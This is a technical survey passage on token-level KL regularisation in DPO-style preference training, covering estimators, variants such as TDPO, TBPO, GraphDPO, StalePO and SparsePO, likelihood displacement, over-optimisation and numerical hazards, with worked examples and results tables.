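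Zhang and Ba give versions for both directions of the KL. In their estimators, adding only the exact and sampled parts makes the gradient wrong by plus or minus the gradient of the top k tokens' total probability. They cancel this error with a correction term whose value is always zero. The corrected estimators have an unbiased value and gradient for any k, and their memory use per position grows with k instead of the vocabulary size.

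Their search experiment shows how much the choice of estimator can matter.

| KL term | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| k3 | Fixed | 31.2% |
| k3 | EMA | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse | EMA | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse, plus an entropy term | EMA | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward | EMA | 42.3% |

The entropy term moves probability from the top k tokens to the rest of the vocabulary. Reverse KL matched forward KL only with this term, and forward KL kept the policy's next-token distributions more varied for most of training. With k = 32, dropping the sampled part hardly changed the forward KL result (42.2%).

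Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, measured the memory savings directly, again outside DPO. They train "lenses", small decoders that turn a model's intermediate results into next-token predictions. Each lens learns by minimising the forward KL from the model's final distribution, the same kind of divergence as in TDPO. They compare two approximations, which they call subset KL:

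- **Top-k** keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales both distributions to sum to 1 over them. This is biased, but it avoids computing the lens's other logits.
- **Top-k plus sampling** keeps the original probabilities and samples the remaining tokens, which makes the value and gradient unbiased. It still needs the sum over the whole vocabulary that normalises the lens's probabilities.

The results below are for lenses on GPT-2 Small. The KL columns show how much the trained lenses diverged from the model, so lower is better.

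| Training objective | Tokens scored | KL, final layer | KL, average over layers | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KL | all | 0.043 | 0.600 | 16.3 GB |
| Top-k | 512 | 0.050 | 0.903 | 4.8 GB |
| Top-k plus sampling | 256 + 256 | 0.067 | 0.637 | 8.2 GB |
| Sampling only | 512 | 0.194 | 0.879 | 8.2 GB |

The biased version did well at the final layer, where a lens's predictions are already close to the model's, but badly on average, mainly because of the early layers. A DPO policy starts as a copy of its reference, so at first it resembles the final-layer case. But if the policy moves half its probability to tokens outside the top k and leaves the proportions within the top k unchanged, the rescaled top-k KL is zero. DPO can cause this kind of drift, so the unbiased version seems safer for preference training.

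A careless implementation can also lose the memory savings. Each position needs a different set of rows from the output matrix, and copying them for 8,192 positions, with 512 tokens per position and a hidden size of 4,096, takes 68.7 GB. Pettyjohn and colleagues wrote a GPU kernel that computes the selected logits without the copy and needs 0.15 GB. Fused kernels can also compute the exact KL without storing the full distributions, so approximation is worthwhile mainly when the exact KL takes too much computation, not just too much memory.

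### A sampled KL that fades out: GraphDPO

GraphDPO is an online relative of DPO that includes a sampled token-level KL. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy and rank them by an automatic check, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Responses with equal scores form a group, and the loss compares each response with all those in lower groups. If s_i is β times the log-ratio of response i, its loss is

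−s_i + log( exp(s_i) + Σ_j exp(s_j) )

where j runs over the lower-ranked responses. With two responses and a strict preference, this is the DPO loss.

The KL term is the log-ratio of each sampled token, averaged over each response's tokens and then across responses. Its coefficient rises and then decays to zero, so the term steadies early training and has no effect by the end. The reference model stays fixed throughout.

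Because the responses come from the policy, the log-ratios are valid k1 samples, and Liu and colleagues argue that minimising their average therefore penalises divergence from the reference. But it doesn't if the training code simply differentiates the average, because the reference model's probabilities are constants and drop out of the gradient. The expected gradient would then be zero if the log-ratios were not divided by response length T. Dividing by T makes it the gradient of the average of 1/T, so the term would favour longer responses and would not pull the policy towards the reference. HyPO avoids the problem by using the log-ratio to weight each response's gradient. The code printed in the GraphDPO paper includes the graph loss but not the KL term, so it doesn't show which gradient the training used.

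GraphDPO outperformed DPO on three tests with 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Both methods had eight responses per prompt, but DPO used only the best and worst.

| Method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
| GraphDPO | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |
| GraphDPO with verified solutions | 92.75% | 88.87% | 73.76% |

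The main comparisons vary the structure of the preference loss, the number of responses and the use of verified solutions. They don't isolate the effect of the KL term, so the gains are evidence for the graph loss rather than for a fading KL.

### TBPO: a preference at every token

Token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO) uses a KL estimate for a different purpose. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced it in *TokenRatio*, start from the same objective at each prefix as TDPO but change the model of preferences. TDPO adds up the advantages of a response's tokens and compares the totals. TBPO compares the two responses position by position:

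P(y_w,t preferred to y_l,t) = σ( S(s_w,t, y_w,t) − S(s_l,t, y_l,t) )

Here s_w,t and s_l,t are the two prefixes at position t, and S is a score for a token at its prefix. TBPO-Q uses TDPO's Q_ref as the score, and TBPO-A uses TDPO's advantage, A_ref.

Substituting the formulas for Q_ref and A_ref from TDPO gives a margin for each position:

m_t = β · ( log-ratio of y_w,t − log-ratio of y_l,t − log w_t )

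The state weight w_t corrects for the difference between the prefixes. It depends on the prefixes but not on the two tokens that follow them:

- TBPO-Q: w_t = Z(s_l,t) / Z(s_w,t)
- TBPO-A: w_t = exp( KL_l,t − KL_w,t ), where each KL is the per-token forward KL between the reference model and the optimal policy at that prefix

In TBPO-Q, Z is larger at prefixes from which the expected reward under the reference model is higher. If the chosen response's prefix already has the higher expected reward, w_t is below 1 and −log w_t is positive. Earlier tokens then account for part of the preference, so a smaller log-ratio at the current token is enough to account for the rest.

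The "Bregman" in the name refers to a family of measures of the mismatch between a ratio and its estimate. TBPO uses them to fit e^(−m_t) to the odds that judges prefer the rejected token, and averages the loss over positions up to the end of the shorter response. With the settings in the experiments, the loss at one position works out as

( e^(−m_t) − m_t − 1 ) / 4

At a margin of zero, the TBPO loss has the same slope as the DPO loss, −1/2. As the margin grows, DPO's slope approaches zero but TBPO's approaches −1/4, so TBPO keeps separating tokens that are already far apart.

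Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough model and data covering every case, minimising the loss gives the best policy at each prefix. The proof depends on the token-level preference model, which is a strong assumption. Judges label whole responses, and the tokens at position 50 of two differently worded answers may be unrelated. The paper also defines the preference between two longer prefixes as the product of the preferences at each token. If judges prefer one response's token 90% of the time at each of two positions, the product is 81% for that response and 1% for the other, which leaves 18% unassigned. Nguyen and colleagues reply that TBPO compares growing prefixes rather than isolated tokens, and that w_t prevents the whole difference from being attributed to a single token.

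#### Estimating the state weight

Nguyen and colleagues describe the exact Z and KL terms as either intractable or expensive, so they replace both. For TBPO-Q, a small network with one hidden layer reads the language model's final hidden state and predicts log Z. Its gradients don't reach the language model. For TBPO-A, the current policy stands in for the unknown optimal policy, and a k3 estimate replaces the sum over the vocabulary. With v = π_θ(z | s) / π_ref(z | s), the estimate is

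v − 1 − log v

This is the correct form of k3 for a forward KL when z is sampled from the reference model, as the paper's appendix defines it. But the appendix doesn't specify whether training samples such a token at every prefix or reuses the dataset token, which may not have been sampled from the reference model.

After "The sky is", the forward KL is 0.092, but the estimate is 0.064 if the dataset token is "blue" and 0.193 if it is "green". Using the estimate would make the weight depend on the tokens being compared, which w_t is meant to avoid. It would also remove the logarithms from the margin, because adding the estimate, v − 1 − log v, to a token's log-ratio, log v, leaves v − 1. The margin at each position would become β times the difference between the two tokens' probability ratios. A rejected token's ratio can't fall below zero, so lowering its probability further would soon stop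 adding to the margin.

#### Results

Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback and averaged their scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |
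| TBPO with w_t fixed at 1 | – | 68.37 |

Each TBPO average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, judging by the errors reported for the individual tests. Those errors reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. One of the largest gains over DPO was in school mathematics, where TBPO-Q raised Mistral's score from 34.87 to 39.34.

Fixing the state weight w_t at 1 removes both the correction for different prefixes and the KL estimate. On Llama 3, this version kept half of TBPO-A's 4.26-point advantage over DPO, so the position-by-position loss seems to matter about as much as the state weight.

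TBPO-Q and TBPO-A score almost the same, and Nguyen and colleagues say this is because both methods estimate the same correction. But by TDPO's formulas, β · log Z is the sum of V_ref, the value of the prefix under the reference model, and β times the forward KL. The two corrections therefore agree only when both prefixes have the same V_ref. Similar scores also don't show that either estimate is accurate.

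TBPO also did well in comparisons by AI judges. On 200 prompts from Anthropic HH, DeepSeek-V3 preferred TBPO-A's answer to the dataset's chosen response 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for TDPO and 87.5% for DPO. TBPO's answers were shorter than the other methods', so length doesn't explain the preference. TBPO was more sensitive to wrong labels. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs, TBPO-A's average on Llama 3 fell from 70.50 to 67.63, slightly below TDPO's score with clean labels.

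## How training becomes unstable

TDPO has the same instabilities as DPO, and its KL term can add others. DPO can make preferred answers less likely, and it can make a model worse as training continues. The KL term changes how much weight each preference pair gets, and a careless implementation of the term can make a training run fail.

### Chosen responses that become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The margin between chosen and rejected responses can still grow, because the log-probability of the rejected responses falls further. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

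Razin and colleagues showed that displacement happens even without the long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity that earlier researchers had blamed for it. In their experiments, the model read a statement and answered with one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this with ten different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over the ten runs.

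| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

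When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen answer, which is harmless, but when their meanings were similar, some of it went to answers that meant the opposite of the chosen one.

This happens because the logits share parameters. If every logit could move independently, a DPO step on "No" against "Never" would raise the first, lower the second by the same amount and leave the others alone, so "No" would become more likely. In a real model, each logit is the inner product of the hidden state and a vector for that token, called its unembedding. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction W_w − W_l, where W_w and W_l are the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. The logit of any token z then changes in proportion to

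⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for the chosen token "No", (2, 1) for the rejected token "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". A training step moves the hidden state by (−1, −1), so the three logits change by −1, −3 and +1. The margin grows because the logit of "Never" falls more than that of "No", but it is "Yes" that gains probability. The step also updates the unembeddings, which raises the logit of "No", so "No" loses probability only if the change in the hidden state has a stronger effect.

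For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden states at all positions of the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) compares models trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback preference pairs. The groups had different CHES scores, which measure how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses are. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell during training, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Earlier work had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a predictor of this fall, but it didn't predict it here.

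High-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a pair with T_w chosen and T_l rejected tokens would score T_w · (T_l − T_w). A pair with 200 chosen and 600 rejected tokens would score 80,000, and swapping the lengths would give −240,000. Real hidden states differ, but for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states from different responses were positive.

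The most serious result came from an attempt to use DPO to make the chat models Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse more unsafe requests. The researchers sampled two answers from the model for each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B, with similar drops on the test prompts. The training had no helpfulness objective, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

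Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO usually improves models.

### 3D-Properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three linked tendencies in DPO: a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. Their argument uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses, p_w and p_l:

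(∂L/∂p_l) / (∂L/∂p_w) = −p_w / p_l

When β is below 1 and p_l approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen response approaches zero.

This result is less alarming than it looks, because training changes logits rather than probabilities. Multiplying each derivative by its probability gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability, which is equal in size for the two responses. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for single-token logits are on the same scale for both responses, so DPO may not be numerically unstable at a single token. They argue that the three tendencies still matter over whole responses.

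In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, DPO training at first made the chosen responses more likely. Later in the 500 epochs, their probability fell, while two responses that never appeared in the preference data became more likely. Real DPO runs use each preference pair only a few times, so the toy model exaggerates the effect.

The researchers then trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems. For on-policy data, the model wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. For off-policy data, the chosen response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected response came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

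| Source of chosen | Source of rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | | 44.5% |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Baichuan | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Baichuan | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

The chosen responses became less likely only in the run with the best score. The same was true of the 13-billion-parameter model, where scores differed more between runs. That model scored 32.2% before DPO, 37.1% after training on Baichuan's own answers and 26.8% after training on fully off-policy data. A small fall in the chosen responses' likelihood therefore doesn't by itself indicate failure. Yan and colleagues attribute the better score to a slower fall in the rejected responses' likelihood. But changing the source of the answers also changes their quality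 and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

### Over-optimisation

A model is over-optimised when further training moves it away from its reference and makes its answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in RLHF, where the policy exploits errors in a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

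In one set of experiments, researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses reaches a fixed target. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL from the reference and then fell. When the KL constraint was weak, performance peaked after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

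The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from the earlier work on RLHF. With d for the square root of the KL, and constants a and b,

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the win rate against the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood on held-out data. As these responses became less likely, the win rate rose at first and then declined. They conclude that some fall in likelihood is necessary for improvement. The plots show only a correlation, but they are consistent with the Baichuan results.

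The usual training statistics don't show when the win rate starts to fall. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate, and training loss predicted it no better. Developers therefore have to judge generated answers during training to catch over-optimisation. A length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent the decline.

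Rafailov and colleagues' explanation, which resembles the coverage argument, is that preference data don't constrain the policy on responses outside the data. They tested this by training a small recurrent network to choose sequences of actions, using a single preference between two sequences. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

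### Keeping the chosen response likely

One remedy, DPO-Positive (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the policy makes the chosen response less likely than the reference model does. In the earlier example, log-ratios of −2 and −5 give a margin of 0.3 at β = 0.1. If the penalty is β times the 2 nats that the chosen response has lost, the margin falls to 0.1. The loss is then no longer the same as for log-ratios of +3 and 0, which still give a margin of 0.3.

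Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO uses different values of β for the chosen and rejected responses. If these are 0.1 and 0.08 respectively, log-ratios of +3 and 0 give a margin of 0.3, but log-ratios of −2 and −5 give only 0.2. On two mathematics tests, its full-mark rate was barely higher than DPO's (30.1% against 29.9% and 81.2% against 80.2%).

Another option is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of the pairs they discarded contained two answers of the same kind. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a fine-tuning term didn't stop over-optimisation at β = 0.01. It also lowered the GPT-4 win rate on Anthropic HH from 71.1% to 66.5%.

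### Importance sampling

Nguyen and colleagues had shown that DPO's implicit KL control weakens as the policy moves away from the reference model that wrote the data. Their remedy, IS-DAAs, is a family of losses that reweight offline pairs to imitate on-policy ones. In the DPO version, IS-DPO, the loss for each pair is multiplied by

w = [ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] · [ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

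If the reference model generated both responses, this weight converts an average over the reference model's responses into an average over the policy's. The products can become very large for long responses, so the method caps them. However, the printed formula takes a maximum where it should take a minimum to cap them.

For log-ratios of −2 and −5, the pair's weight is e^(−7), or about 0.001, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The average ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's fell during training, and the researchers compare the result to early stopping. The method mainly stops pushing the policy further from the reference model. It can't detect a response that the reference model never produces.

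In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was trained for two epochs to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model in place of human judges. At β = 0.01, most of the methods compared with IS-DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO kept its performance, and its KL levelled off at about 30 nats. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than the others and scored higher, so a stronger constraint alone doesn't explain its benefit.

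The gains were smaller on general chat. IS-DPO won 74.0% of the comparisons GPT-4 judged on Anthropic HH, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 6.33%, compared with 5.81% for DPO and 6.85% for χ-PO, which adds another divergence to the KL.

### StalePO: a per-token KL for displaced probability

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequential forward KL to control where displaced probability goes. Its preference data came from translators who had corrected the output of an old translation system at Amazon. The new model, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, already produced better translations overall than the corrected texts, although the corrected texts were better in style and fluency. Making the corrected texts, which were the chosen responses, more likely would therefore teach the model to translate worse.

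StalePO instead lowers the likelihood of both responses, and lowers the rejected one more. For each response, let

S = β · ( log-ratio + α · K )

where K is the sequential forward KL. The loss is

L_StalePO = σ(S_w) − σ(S_w − S_l) + λ · max( 0, log[ π_ref(y_b | x) / π_θ(y_b | x) ] )

Here y_b is a translation that the new model generated before training. The last term is an anchor that acts only if this translation becomes less likely than it was at the start.

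With α = 1, S is the quantity that TDPO1 compares between the two responses, but StalePO's outer loss changes the effect of the KL term. In TDPO1, more divergence on the chosen response always lowers the loss. In StalePO, the derivative of the loss with respect to S_w is σ′(S_w) − σ′(S_w − S_l), where σ′ is the slope of σ and is largest at zero. This derivative is positive whenever S_w is closer to zero than S_w − S_l is. For example, with S_w = −1 and S_l = −4, it is 0.197 − 0.045, or about 0.15. When the derivative is positive, the loss rises with both K_w and K_l, so the KL term penalises divergence on both responses.

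The researchers removed parts of the loss in turn and trained on about 24,000 English–Hindi examples. An AI judge checked each translated segment for seven kinds of error. The last column shows the percentage-point change in the share of segments that passed every check.

| Method | Lowers both | Anchor | Per-token KL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | no | −0.4 |
| TDPO | no | no | yes | +0.5 |
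| APO-Down | yes | no | no | +0.6 |
| BAPO | no | yes | no | −0.2 |
| BAPO-Down | yes | yes | no | +7.4 |
| StalePO | yes | yes | yes | +14.9 |

Adding the KL term to the other two parts doubled the gain, but TDPO alone did no better than the starting model, given a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found that StalePO gained 13.8 points. The gain for English–Turkish was 4.6 points, but in Hindi the share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points.

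Dhaipule and colleagues argue that without the KL term, the policy could concentrate each next-token distribution on a few tokens. They report pass rates and KL gaps but don't measure this concentration, so the table is stronger evidence that the KL term helps than that it helps by preventing concentration. Each result also comes from a single training run, in a setting where the preferred answers are unusually poor targets.

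### What happens when a token's probability approaches zero

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the per-token KL and its gradient are both zero. Any instability the KL term adds must therefore develop later. One possible source is the forward KL, which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under the reference model.

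Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training drives the second token's probability, p, towards zero. The gradients below are with respect to that token's logit.

| p | Forward KL | Gradient of forward KL | Reverse KL | Gradient of reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.032 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.34 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.0008 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.18 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.0000002 |

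The forward KL contains the term −0.2 · log p, which has no upper limit. But the KL's gradient with respect to a logit is π_θ − π_ref, a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The absolute values of these differences add up to at most 2 over the vocabulary. The gradient of a dataset token's log-ratio has the same bounds, because it is 1 − π_θ for that token's logit and −π_θ for every other logit. With α = 1, the KL term's logit gradients therefore can't exceed the limit that already applies to DPO's own terms. The parameter gradients can still be large if small changes to the parameters have large effects on the logits.

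The gradient of the reverse KL for token i is

π_θ(i) · [ log( π_θ(i) / π_ref(i) ) − KL( π_θ || π_ref ) ]

The reverse-KL gradient on a token's logit contains the factor π_θ(i), so it shrinks towards zero when the token's probability does, and the penalty then does little to help the token recover. The forward KL still pulls the logit up with a strength of 0.2.

The reverse KL can have a large gradient on tokens that the reference model almost never produces. If the policy gives two tokens equal probability but the reference model gives one of them 10⁻⁸, the reverse KL is 8.5 and its gradient for that token is 4.6, compared with 0.5 for the forward KL. For a fixed reference model, the reverse KL at a prefix can't exceed minus the log of the smallest reference probability. However, unlike the forward KL's gradient, its gradient has no bound that holds for all reference models.

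These bounds apply to exact KLs, whereas a sampled estimate such as k3 can spike.

### Longer rejected responses count more

The forward KL has bounded logit gradients, but its value can still distort TDPO because it enters the sigmoid. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), so a pair counts less once the policy has separated its two responses. TDPO1 adds β · (K_l − K_w) inside this σ.

K_l and K_w are sums over tokens, so they grow with length even if the policy has drifted equally far at every position. If the KL averages 0.05 nats per token on both responses, a 200-token chosen response gives K_w = 10 and a 600-token rejected response gives K_l = 30. With β = 0.1, the KL term β(K_l − K_w) is 2. At a margin of 2, the weight is then 0.12 in DPO and 0.5 in TDPO1.

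In the table, only the lengths vary. The margin is 2 and the KL is 0.05 nats per token throughout, and TDPO2 uses α = 0.5.

| Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | β · (K_l − K_w) | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 600 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Under TDPO1, the pair with 200 chosen and 600 rejected tokens gets about 28 times the weight of the pair with these lengths reversed. If the KLs stay the same, the policy has to raise the margin from 2 to 4 to reduce the first pair's weight to 0.12. With β = 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios has to widen from 20 to 40 nats.

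The weight never exceeds 1, and DPO's own weight also approaches 1 when the policy gets a pair's ranking badly wrong. Reweighting therefore can't make the gradient arbitrarily large. But it can continue training on pairs that DPO would already have stopped training on, and it can let a few pairs with long rejected responses dominate a batch.

The pairs that gain weight also tend to have high CHES scores and cause the most displacement, but the KL term's gradient restrains the policy on the rejected responses in those pairs. Zeng and colleagues don't break down their results by length, so their experiments don't show which effect is stronger. The reweighting might even reduce DPO's tendency to lengthen answers, because pairs with a shorter chosen response count more.

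Dividing each sequential KL by its response's length would remove this dependence. In the example, both averages would be 0.05, so the KL term would be zero. But TDPO's derivation produces sums, so a loss that used averages would no longer follow from it.

### A numerical hazard in the published code

TDPO's published code multiplies 0 by −∞ when a reference probability rounds to zero, which makes the loss undefined. This can easily happen in float16. In float32, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token's probability rounds to zero if its log-probability is below about −104, but ordinary logits rarely spread that far. However, some programs exclude unused vocabulary entries by setting their logits to minus infinity, which gives a probability of exactly zero in any format.

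Once the loss is undefined, a single optimiser step can make all the weights being trained undefined too. A stop-gradient on the KL doesn't prevent this, because the KL's value is still part of the loss.

The code takes the logarithm of the reference model's softmax. The fix is to compute the log-probabilities directly with a log-softmax, as the code already does for the policy, and exponentiate them to get the probabilities. If a token's log-probability is −120, its probability then rounds to zero but its log-probability stays finite, so their product is zero. The sum must still leave out entries with logits of minus infinity.

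This hazard is apparent from the code itself. Zeng and colleagues don't report a run that failed in this way.

### How sensitive training is to α and β

There is little direct evidence about how easily TDPO-style training fails. In Zeng and colleagues' plots, the KLs grow at different rates, but no run diverges. In their only sensitivity test, larger values of α made the reward harder to optimise.

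Dhaipule and colleagues tested StalePO with α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. All four values clearly beat the starting model, and 0.25 worked best, so an even lower value might do better. In their training curves, the methods that use DPO's sigmoid loss drifted moderately from the model's original translations but didn't collapse. APO-Down, which lowers the likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected translations without an anchor, kept drifting from the originals throughout training.

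The two tests of α used different losses and tasks, so they don't point to a generally safe value. Neither paper reports how TDPO's results change with β or how much they vary between repeated training runs.

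## Giving each token its own KL weight

Standard DPO multiplies every token's log-ratio by the same β. In a positive film review, "brilliant" may decide the preference while "the" has no bearing on it, yet a one-nat change in either log-ratio counts equally. A β high enough to keep the ordinary words' probabilities near the reference model's also limits how far training can move the probabilities of the few words that matter. Several methods therefore give each token its own coefficient. Some apply it only to the log-ratios, which takes little more compute than DPO. Others also apply it to a full-vocabulary KL.

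### What a coefficient for each position does

Let β_t be the coefficient at position t, and s_t the prefix there. The objective at that position is to maximise

E_{z from π_θ} [ r(s_t, z) ] − β_t · KL( π_θ(· | s_t) || π_ref(· | s_t) )

As in TDPO, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by an exponential, here exp(r(s_t, z)/β_t), with a partition function Z(s_t) for each prefix. Solving for the reward gives

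r(s_t, z) = β_t · log[ π_opt(z | s_t) / π_ref(z | s_t) ] + β_t · log Z(s_t)

Adding up these rewards over both responses turns the margin into

Σ_t β_w,t · (log-ratio of y_w,t) − Σ_t β_l,t · (log-ratio of y_l,t)

plus terms in log Z, which researchers either drop, as in TGDPO, or convert into KLs, as in TDPO.

The derivation gives a token with a larger β_t more weight in the margin, even though a larger β_t is supposed to hold the policy closer to the reference model. If two candidate tokens at one prefix differ in reward by 0.1, their log-ratios under the best policy differ by 0.5 when β_t is 0.2 and by 2 when β_t is 0.05. But DPO's gradient on a dataset token's log-probability is proportional to that token's β_t. At the start of training, the gradient's size is 0.1 for β_t = 0.2 and 0.025 for β_t = 0.05, so training pushes four times as hard on the token that the objective would restrain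 more.

The conflict arises because the objective assumes that every token's reward is known, while a preference label constrains only the total reward for each response. Gradient descent puts most of the change in that total on the heavily weighted tokens. In a DPO-style loss, giving a token a larger weight in the margin therefore lets it move further.

### SparsePO: masks on the log-ratios and the KL

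*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) starts from TDPO's objective and sets each token's KL weight to β_t = β · m_t, where the mask m_t is between 0 and 1. It argues that only the tokens that matter to the preference need to stay close to the reference model, and that loosening the constraint on the others will make responses more varied.

Their loss has one mask for the log-ratios and one for the per-token KLs. The two can be identical, as the derivation requires, or separate. The researchers tried two ways of computing them:

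- **MaPO** takes the mask directly from the reference model's internal activations. It averages the activations at each token, standardises these averages across the response, and then averages over the parts of the network. Standardised values have a mean of zero, so the formula as printed gives some tokens negative weights.
- **SparsePO** learns the mask during training. Each layer of the reference model has a small set of weights that turns its hidden state into one number, and a final set combines the layers. For Pythia 1.4B this adds only about 49,000 weights. A ReLU function replaces negative results with zero, so many tokens drop out of the loss altogether.

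A mask of exactly zero is outside the derivation, which divides by m_t.

#### A reversed KL term

Christopoulou and colleagues state that their loss becomes TDPO's when every mask is 1, but their printed formula differs from TDPO's in both the sign of the KL term and the direction of the divergence. They subtract β · (R_w − R_l) from the margin, where R_w and R_l are the masked sequential reverse KLs on the chosen and rejected responses. For TDPO, Zeng and colleagues subtract β · (K_l − K_w), where K_w and K_l are forward KLs on the same responses.

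The change appears in the appendix to *SparsePO*, where the derivation replaces the average log-ratio under the reference model (which equals minus the forward KL) with the reverse KL. In the three-word example, this changes the value from −0.092 to +0.085.

As printed, the loss penalises divergence on the chosen response and rewards it on the rejected one, which is the opposite of what TDPO was meant to do. A learned mask could then lower the loss by giving more weight to the KL terms of rejected tokens. The code may differ from the printed formula.

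#### Results

On the film-review task with GPT-2 Large, Christopoulou and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 20. MaPO achieved a higher reward than DPO at moderate KL. The learned masks let the policy move much further from the reference model than any baseline, with little or no loss of reward. TDPO2 achieved no higher reward than TDPO1, although Zeng and colleagues had found TDPO2 better. The learned log-ratio mask was zero for about 80% of tokens at the start of training, and in some runs that share fell to 20% by the end.

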